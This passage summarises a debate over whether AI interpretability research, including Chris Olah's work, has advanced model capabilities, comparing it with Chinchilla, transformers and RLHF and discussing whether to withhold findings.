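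Another commenter thought it was a mistake to look for a single invention, because Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks and had probably led to many better decisions about capabilities. The commenter compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine-learning research even though nobody can name a model it improved. The sceptic replied that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere and asked for an example.

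In a separate discussion, a defender of interpretability gave some examples of large improvements that didn't require anyone to know what individual parts of a network were doing. The 2022 "Chinchilla" result corrected a mistake in earlier advice about how much text to train a model on, and the transformer came from thinking about how to do as much computation as possible in parallel. The defender compared interpretability to running an economy by making friends with random citizens, which would teach a finance minister something but would be a worse place to start than interest rates.

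These examples are persuasive about the past, but they are a selection, and the defender said they couldn't discuss current ones. They also suggest that interpretability is a safer choice than some other safety research. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Many people consider it an alignment technique, but it arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. No interpretability result has had an effect as easy to identify.

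Both sides expect this to change if interpretability starts to work better. Engineers who can see why a model fails should find it easier to fix, and many more people are trying to improve capabilities than safety. Some suggest choosing narrow research questions whose answers would mainly help with safety, or holding back findings that seem likely to help developers build stronger models. For a team at a frontier developer, secrecy only partly solves the problem, because it keeps the findings from competitors but not from the colleagues who train the company's own models.
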